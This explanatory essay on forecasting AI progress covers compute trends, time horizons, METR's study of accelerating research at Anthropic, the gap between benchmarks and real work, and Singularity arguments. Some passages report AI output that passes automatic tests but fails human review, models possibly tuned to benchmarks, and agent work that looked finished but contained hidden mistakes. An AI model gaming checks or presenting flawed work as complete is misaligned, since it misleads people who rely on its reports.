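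The model holds only if extra compute affects the horizon in the same way at every scale. To check this, the researchers used two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of different sizes that share the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic axes, the points fell close to parallel straight lines across about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the lines levelled off slightly at the top of that range. Two families are thin evidence, and the researchers do not call it decisive.

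They then used OpenAI's own projection of its spending as an input. Under that projection, compute grows at about the usual pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A month-long horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than on the trend line. Longer tasks and stricter success rates are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after 2028.

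Whitfill and colleagues also varied their assumptions. When they let human labour contribute to finding algorithms, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. When they let the returns to compute diminish, as the levelling-off suggests they might, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Kwa and colleagues had expected a milder effect because companies would partly make up for scarce compute by investing more in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues' main model rules that out because finding new algorithms in it also requires compute.

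The model predicted a working-week horizon in about 2030, two years later than the seven-month trend line did, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached it in 2026. Horizons had begun to double faster while growth in chip sales was slowing. The mechanism may still hold, because total chip sales don't measure the compute that one company uses, and OpenAI's projected slowdown hasn't started yet. But this shows that the ratio between the two growth rates, which the model treats as constant, can change within two years.

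### Erdil's case against extending today's abilities

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that a trend line can describe progress only on tasks that AI already does to some degree. He accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for those tasks, but he expects most of AI's economic value to come from tasks that AI cannot yet do at all. Scores on such a task stay near zero for years, so a trend line through them puts success decades or centuries away.

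Past forecasts went wrong in this way. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne argued that computers would be good at tasks whose procedures a programmer could spell out. Soon afterwards, neural networks made spelling them out unnecessary. Some economists later described AI as a technology for making predictions, shortly before it began to write essays and draw pictures. Erdil reprints a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do, which omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics.

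Erdil now argues mainly against economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The estimate draws on studies suggesting that AI could affect 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and that AI would make these tasks about 17.6% more productive. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.23 × 0.176 ≈ 0.8%. Erdil finds this reasonable for improved versions of today's language models, but each factor describes the AI of the early 2020s. If better systems doubled both the share of tasks affected and the share of those that are profitable to automate, the result would be four times as large.

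For tasks that AI cannot do, he starts from the human brain, which shows that they are possible and roughly how much computation they take. The brain performs something like 10^15 operations a second, and a person has lived about 10^9 seconds by the age of 30, so learning to be an adult takes about 10^24 operations. The largest training runs passed that total in about 2023. For most tasks, developers can also supply as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

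Evolution found that algorithm, and physical limits mean it cannot have used more than about 10^45 operations. Erdil guesses that AI researchers have used between 10^26 and 10^30 so far and will use a thousand times more by 2030. He assumes that the number needed is equally likely to fall within any power of ten between the present total and 10^45. A thousandfold increase covers three powers of ten, so the chance of success by 2030 is 3/15, or 20%, if the present total is 10^30, and 3/19, or 16%, if it is 10^26. He halves the answer to allow for doubts about the model, which gives about 10%, and adds that companies could raise the odds by using more compute to make up for a worse algorithm.

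These numbers depend almost entirely on the upper limit. If the search needed at most 10^35 operations, the same method would give 33% to 60%. Spreading the probability evenly over powers of ten expresses ignorance, since the data don't show where in that huge range the answer lies. The approach also has almost no scored forecasts to compare with those from trend extrapolation. Erdil himself does not expect human-level AI soon. Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, introduces him as someone whose timelines run to 2045 or later. Those timelines are compatible with the approach, because at three powers of ten every five years, the search would pass the halfway point between about 2037 and 2041, and later if spending slowed.

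Progress in mathematics has since given his argument some support. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who notes that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. Yet METR found that progress on mathematics benchmarks had not sped up much. Pachocki reports something similar at OpenAI, where one model answered a series of long-standing questions after a modest upgrade to its pretraining. He says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. So the underlying curve was fairly easy to extend, but it was harder to predict which abilities would come with each step along it. No estimate based on the brain gave a date for those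 abilities either, though.

### When AI does the research

Recursive self-improvement would steepen the trend by making research labour grow faster. Companies have increased research labour by hiring, and OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If AI can do the research, labour grows with the number of copies a company can run, and each copy does more work as models improve.

Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. In one version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, labour has a weight of 0.67 in producing new algorithms and compute has the rest. If AI supplies all the labour, in proportion to *A*, and compute stays fixed, the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *A*^(0.67*λ* − *β*). Growth then speeds up without limit if 0.67 × *λ*/*β* is greater than 1 and fades if it is less. They estimate *λ*/*β* at about 0.95 for OpenAI, which gives 0.64.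 If labour were the only input, the result would be 0.95, just below the threshold.

A loop below the threshold still amplifies every other input. With a value of 0.64, extra experiments that would improve algorithms by 10% without the loop would eventually improve them by about 30%.

Estimates of the loop's strength differ widely. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he says he may be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say the whole debate rests on shakier data than most people realise and recommend experiments as the best way to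 improve it.

For now AI mostly helps human researchers, and making them more productive speeds up overall progress by much less. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates the effect for spring 2026. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, while Greenblatt put the figure at about 1.6. Because experiments still have to wait for compute, Todd reckons that 1.6 times the labour productivity speeds up progress about 1.2 times. If the same relationship held for larger gains, researchers would have to become about six times as productive to double the pace of progress.

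Kwa (2026) tried to infer researchers' productivity from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled an individual researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the weak one is that a line has kept its value, since AI makes code easy to write. Even if researchers' output did double, overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast, based on Todd's estimate of how one affects the other.

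### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. The METR staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to the extracts that Zvi published, they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

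The public evidence is mostly benchmark scores, which Anthropic combines in its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic had earlier estimated that the index's slope had risen 1.7-fold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. People who could see only the public models had less reason to think the slope had changed.

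METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR reached this estimate partly by ruling out other causes. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Rodriguez explains in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, since the slope changed at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Kwa and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that AI would do a substantial share of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, but the effect seems to have begun somewhat earlier.

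Employees told METR in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as an equal gain in the company's.

The larger difficulty is how much Anthropic redacted from a report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements.

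Ord offers the best-known alternative reading of the scores. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he finds that progress sped up only about 1.4-fold. Whitfill and colleagues' figures make a jump of this size believable. Todd estimates from the model's price that it is about five times larger. Five times the compute would lengthen the time horizon about 2.1-fold, or roughly one doubling, which is about four months of progress at the recent pace. This matches Todd's estimate that Mythos was about four months ahead of schedule.

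Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the scores, which are just the part of the evidence that Anthropic let the public see. He is right, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

METR gives further reasons for caution. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. The acceleration also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with its rivals' models instead of Anthropic's earlier ones, so the company may partly have been catching up. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, lists other proposed explanations, including models tuned to the benchmarks and a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning. Such a shift could raise scores for a while without changing the pace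 of research.

### Did the companies buy the acceleration?

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated. According to Smith, they also find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. If both are true, spending has risen faster than progress. For example, if the rate of progress doubles and the cost of each unit rises by half, spending triples. Rising inputs would then explain a good part of the acceleration, and the trend would flatten when companies could no longer raise their budgets so quickly. Garicano and Imas's model also suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports a similar objection to METR's study, that Anthropic's compute spending has grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

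METR's finding about training compute does not answer this, because research spending also covers experiments, salaries and the AI agents themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) puts the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents at more than $600 in mid-August, at the prices customers pay. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts it at $2,400 in October, which would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. METR would describe the agents' work as AI speeding up research, and an economist would count the same bill as a larger input. Both descriptions can be correct, but they imply different futures, because a company cannot quadruple its spending on agents every two months for long unless the agents also become much cheaper.

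OpenAI's figures indicate a smaller change than Anthropic's. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, the company's internal version of the Epoch index has shown frontier models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the trend since late 2024, while a doubling would be 28 points a year. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's steep pretraining gains in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

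Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and long multi-step tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Some of the gap between 1.2-fold and 1.9-fold may come from this choice of tasks, and some from Anthropic starting further behind. The public index rose 20 points in the year to November 2026, about 1.4 times the old rate, which is between the two. The evidence supports a real acceleration across the industry since 2025, but it supports a doubling only at one company and only on work that a computer can check.

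### Signs of a change

Each of these explanations implies something that outsiders could observe over the next year or so:

| What to watch | Sign of a slowdown | Sign of a speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold | Grows much less than 2.5-fold a year | Grows faster again, as in 2023 |
| Largest training runs | Grow no faster than chip sales | Keep growing about fivefold a year |
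| Models that follow an unusually large run | Fall back to the old line | Stay on the steeper one |
| Epoch's public index | Gains about 14 points a year or fewer | Gains 20 or more for a second year |
| Research spending per unit of progress | Keeps rising while budgets level off | Falls while progress continues |

The best test of Ord's reading is how models improve after an unusually large run. If the run caused a single jump, the next few models should improve on one another at the old pace. If AI's help with research is the cause, the gap above the old trend line should widen with each release. In the spring, Todd said the next one or two big releases were the ones to watch on Epoch's index, and Claude Fable 5.2 later came out about six points above trend. A second year of such gains would be much harder to explain as a one-off.

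The price of compute is harder to interpret. It used to fall by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. He expects rapid improvement in algorithms to push prices up, since each chip would then do more valuable work. But a shortage of chips, which would slow progress, also raises prices. Telling which was happening would require knowing the pace of improvement as well as the price.

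Bottlenecks may also move as AI takes over more of the work. OpenAI expects that its researchers will spend more of their time on tasks that are hard to automate, and that compute could matter more as other limits ease. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study and it is not confident in this conclusion.

The companies could also change the slope on purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. OpenAI had already paused some of its reinforcement learning while it tightened security after a hacking incident. Pachocki has since proposed that developers agree on a level of log-perplexity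 that none of them will go below until they can monitor their models better. The OpenAI model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems was at about 0.76, and he expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

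## Do rising scores show rising ability at real work?

People follow benchmark scores and time horizons mainly to learn what AI will be able to do outside the test. A result's external validity is how far it holds for other tasks and settings. Even if METR could measure every time horizon exactly and forecasters could predict every score a year ahead, the trends might still be a poor guide to how much of a programmer's job an AI can do.

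### Why test tasks suit AI

A benchmark needs tasks that every system can attempt on equal terms and that a computer can mark. Lee points out that such tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, and that much real work isn't. A task at work often depends on other tasks and other people, its goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

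Companies' training methods add to the advantage. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable way to recognise success, which Erdil thinks is why clear specifications matter for AI. Kwa writes in his note for METR that companies can train on any task a computer can grade, so a test has to be more realistic than the companies' own training problems to avoid overstating models' ability at all.

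Kwa adds that benchmark designers mostly pick tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. They rarely include tasks that seem out of reach for the next decade, so benchmarks leave out much of the work on which progress may be slowest.

### A constant gap or a growing one

Suppose an AI's time horizon on real work is shorter than its horizon on test tasks by a factor *G*. If *G* never changes, the two trends are parallel lines on a logarithmic chart. The real-work horizon reaches any given length later than the test horizon by

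*d* × log₂ *G*,

where *d* is the doubling time. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a tenfold gap means a delay of about 14 months, whether the forecast is for a week-long horizon or a year-long one.

A growing gap changes the slope. If *G* itself doubles every *g* months, the doubling time on real work is given by

1/*d*_real = 1/*d* − 1/*g*.

If the test horizon doubles every 4.3 months (*d* = 4.3) and the gap doubles every 10, the real-work horizon doubles only every 7.5 months. Five doublings then take 16 months longer than on the test, and ten take 32 months longer. A forecaster can correct for a constant gap once, but a growing gap makes forecasts worse the further ahead they reach. Several studies have measured the size of the gap, but there is much less evidence about whether it is growing.

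### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which forecasters overestimated progress in 2025, uses automatic tests to grade repairs to real software. Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, also care whether the code is readable and whether it breaks something else.

METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes written by five AI models. Nearly all of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR measured the models against that rate. By this standard, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, and the models' scores fell by 24 percentage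 points on average.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests and the review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only a matter of code quality. METR does not conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise a change after a first review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections.

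There is only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainers' approval rates is growing. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the true difference could be zero. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, approval rates rose faster than scores. The gap in percentage points can also grow when maintainers approve a constant share of the code that passes the tests. If they always approve half, the gap grows from 20 points to 40 as scores climb from 40% to 80%.

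### Developers with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The result surprised both METR and outside experts, because the leading models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. AI changes that passed their tests but then needed rewriting could partly explain the slowdown.

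The slowdown did not recur in a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while their agents ran, which made task times hard to measure. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made developers more selective too. The trial is decent evidence that AI stopped slowing experienced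 developers down within about a year, but it can't provide a reliable rate of improvement.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in late November, avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same job. Participants spent eight hours of active work speeding up a script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned each of them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. So the better model made people faster at a piece of real research engineering. But the job was to reduce a number that a computer can measure, which makes it unusually similar to the tasks companies train models on.

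### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how often AI succeeds at work people wanted done. Its researchers routinely give tasks to coding agents, and an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded at each one, excluding tasks with unclear outcomes. OpenAI estimates that the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

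The averages hide large differences. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds two figures to those in OpenAI's summary:

| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

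TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that from August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks.

These rates can be turned into rough time horizons. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups and fit METR's formula, 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), to the two rates for each month:

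| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Steepness *β* | 1.0 | 0.66 |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, compared with 3.6 to 4.3 months on METR's recent trend. So at 50% success, OpenAI's agents improved at real work almost as fast as models improved on tests, but from a much lower level. The 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks is about 18 times the agents' 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because the curve relating success to task length became flatter. The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie far below two hours, the shortest task length with a success rate, and so depend on the shape of the curve.

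Some of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate rather than from better agents. Suppose agents complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If the share of monitoring rises from a third to a half, the overall success rate rises from 43% to 52% with no change in the agents. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In September, the company reported that its researchers used agents more for every kind of work between January and August, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs, two of the tasks agents do best. But it also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work, which would tend to lower success rates. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger.

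### Naam's comparison

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these data to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading about AI's present abilities and rate of improvement. He compares 80% horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He reached the OpenAI figure by raising the company's own to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini Argon model.

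Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam calculates that, on this trend, OpenAI's index score would correspond to a horizon of roughly nine hours and Google's to roughly six hours, which are 33 and 41 times their real horizons. The original *AI 2027* scenario's forecast was more than 100 times too high. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's chart would predict, so the gap is widening.

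The sizes are believable, because the rough fit above gives the same 16 minutes for October without any of his adjustments. But the gap does not necessarily show that METR's chart is wrong about AI, because METR and the companies count different things.

One difference between benchmarks and real work is how they are graded. In the maintainers' study, the same code succeeded half as often when a human reviewer judged it instead of automatic tests. If a stricter grader lowered the success rate at some task length from 60% to 30%, that alone would make the time horizon eight times shorter, given the flat curve METR found for Claude Opus 4.6 (*β* = 0.6).

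METR and OpenAI may also count hours differently. The people METR timed took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, a task it rates at two hours could be a ten-hour task on METR's scale. OpenAI says only that it estimates how long a human would take. Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold and rightly says it can't explain a factor of 33 by itself. But combined with a factor of 8 from a stricter grader, even a fivefold difference would be enough, since 8 × 5 = 40.

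The 80% standard is also hard to apply to messy work. The maintainers approved only 68% of human changes that their projects had already accepted, so by that measure people have no 80% horizon. If one request in ten is bound to fail because it was unclear or impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam allows for such failures and says the uncertainty changes his conclusions little. But neither he nor the companies have a success rate for people given the same requests, which would show how much of the shortfall is due to AI.

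His claim that the gap is growing rests on OpenAI's data alone, because Google published a chart for only one period. OpenAI's data covers a few months in which the mix of tasks was changing. On METR's own tests, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 also fell unusually far behind its 50% horizon. But the gap for Claude Mythos Preview is back within the old range, with an 80% horizon of four hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on Naam's chart.

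For a forecaster, a great deal depends on who is right about the slope. Starting from the October estimates, OpenAI's agents would reach a working month of 167 hours on these dates:

| Success rate | Doubling time | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months, as from March to October | Spring 2029 |
| 80% | 4.3 months, if the gap to METR's trend stays constant | Early 2030 |
| 80% | 19 months, as from March to October | 2041 |

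If METR's trend on test tasks continues from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, it will reach month-long tasks at 50% success in summer 2027. The data support a delay of about two years between passing that milestone on METR's tests and passing it on OpenAI's work, with longer delays only for work that needs high reliability. A date in the 2040s for OpenAI's work depends on extending the trend in seven months of one company's estimates for fifteen years, which is a bolder extrapolation than the ones Naam criticises.

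The agents can be useful even with a short 80% horizon. OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount when asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. A failed attempt wastes little effort if the researcher can spot the failure and try again, but a hidden failure can waste a lot. TechRadar mentions work that looked finished but contained mistakes that took substantial human effort to correct.

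### How the gap differs between kinds of work

Time horizons vary widely with the type of task. Kwa reports that METR's method gives similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models see poorly. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. If visual computer use improved as fast as software does, it would lag software by 23 to 29 months, but the trend on software tasks doesn't show whether it will improve that fast.

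Models also fall short at office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index. The index ranks models well enough, but a record score on it doesn't mean that a model can do the jobs of Epoch AI's employees.

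Research without a clear measure of success is perhaps the hardest case. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test by a team based at Princeton. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their research questions, then gave the questions to leading AI agents with thousands of dollars of credits and six days to work. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

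Some of the agents' ideas impressed the reviewers, but the agents dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. The agents abandoned their most ambitious targets on the first day and never really changed course. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the API budget unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents failed because of poor judgement, which tests with a fixed right answer barely measure.

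Another way to check is to look for AI's effect on what the world produces. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compares public records of discoveries before and after January 2026. Reports of security flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026. The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in 2025 and 36 in those six months. For OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, the count rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose only 10% in the first half of the year, but attacks can come months after a flaw is found.

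Mathematics had probably sped up too, but METR could not measure the change well. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, but that count is a poor measure of their value. In 2026, AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions, which METR counts as weak evidence of acceleration.

Optimization, the work of making programs faster or algorithms more efficient, is a puzzling case. METR followed seven long-running records and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess engine Stockfish had gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 and was still improving at that rate. AI-assisted improvements in two public contests to train small neural networks quickly were not large by the contests' past standards.

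If AI does best where a computer can check the answer, optimization should have been among the first fields to speed up. METR offers several possible explanations for why it was not, including that people have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws, and that AI companies keep their best improvements secret. The records may also have been close to what anyone can achieve, so a good idea now improves them less than it once did. And a large gain on one measurable part of a job can be a small gain on the whole. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one of the main calculations used in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%.

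## How do arguments for a Singularity use trends?

The idea that AI could speed up its own improvement is decades older than any data on the subject. The statistician I. J. Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

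Good's argument does not rely on a trend. He argued about what would follow once people built a machine that could design better machines, and his reasoning would be just as strong or weak if computers had not improved for twenty years. Later writers call the result a Singularity, a point at which self-accelerating technology changes the world beyond prediction. Most of them combine Good's feedback argument with a trend argument, which extends a long curve of past progress until it looks almost vertical. Either argument can fail without the other, since computers could keep getting cheaper even if machines turned out to be poor designers, and feedback could begin after decades of slow progress.

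### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used both arguments in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He used the trend only to estimate a date. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved very steadily for decades. AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He relied on Good's reasoning to predict what would happen next.

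Predicting a date from a steady hardware trend requires knowing how much hardware is enough. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap would take 15 years to close and the second would take 50, so people who agreed about the trend could have predicted either 2007 or 2042.

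He also said that if no Singularity was coming, he would expect engineers to fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and the hardware curves to level off in the early 2000s. Clock speeds did level off in 2004, but the cause was heat, and other measures of computing kept rising.

### Kurzweil's law

The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on trends much more heavily. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001), he argued that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better tools for the next, so progress accelerates. He treated biology and technology as one such process, running from the first cells to computers.

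Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to have applied each decade's final rate to the whole decade, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is about 20,500. A smooth doubling gives about 14,800. The difference hardly matters, because nobody has a unit for measuring a "year of progress".

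His evidence is better for computing, where he could measure calculations per second per dollar. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale and found that the line bent upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

Kurzweil accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But engineers had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, switching each time the old method neared its limit, and he expected them to move next to three-dimensional circuits. This is his answer to people who say that every exponential must flatten. The history of computing supports it, but aircraft are a counterexample, because engineers also kept raising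 the airspeed record by switching to new technologies, and the record stopped rising after 1976.

His law includes a milder feedback loop than Good's. Better computers already help engineers design computers, and they can do so without being cleverer than their designers. In his simplest model, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so the result is ordinary exponential growth.

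### Which kinds of growth reach infinity

A quantity *x* grows exponentially when its rate of growth is proportional to its size:

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, which gives *x* = *x*₀ e^(*kt*).

However far ahead we look, *x* is finite. Growth is hyperbolic when the rate is proportional to the square of the size:

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², which gives *x* = *x*₀ / (1 − *kx*₀*t*).

The denominator of that fraction reaches zero when *t* = 1/(*kx*₀), and *x* becomes infinite at that time. If *x*₀ is 1 and *k* is 0.1 per year, this happens after ten years. The first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, so the total never passes ten years. The same happens, though not always in ten years, whenever the rate is proportional to *x*^*p* with *p* above 1. If *p* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential.

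Growth can have shrinking doubling times without ever becoming infinite. Kurzweil's fuller model adds exponentially growing spending on computing, which makes growth "double exponential". In the long run, its doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these fractions has no upper limit, so the curve is finite at every date. Kurzweil himself says there is no mathematical rupture and that the growth only looks infinite to people living through it.

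The formula Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines has computing per dollar growing about 1.8-fold a year in 2000 and 2.7-fold a year in 2045, his date for the Singularity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects people by then to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The curve has no break in 2045. He chose that date because the curve then reaches a level he considers transformative, and a different threshold would give a different date.

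Some people have fitted true hyperbolas to history. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted one to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. The curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. A simplified version, 200 billion divided by the number of years left until 2027, gives 3.0 billion people for 1960, which is correct. It gives 3.8 billion for 1975, when the actual population was 4.1 billion, and 29 billion for 2020, when it was 7.8 billion. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the original equation did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall below the curve around 1993.

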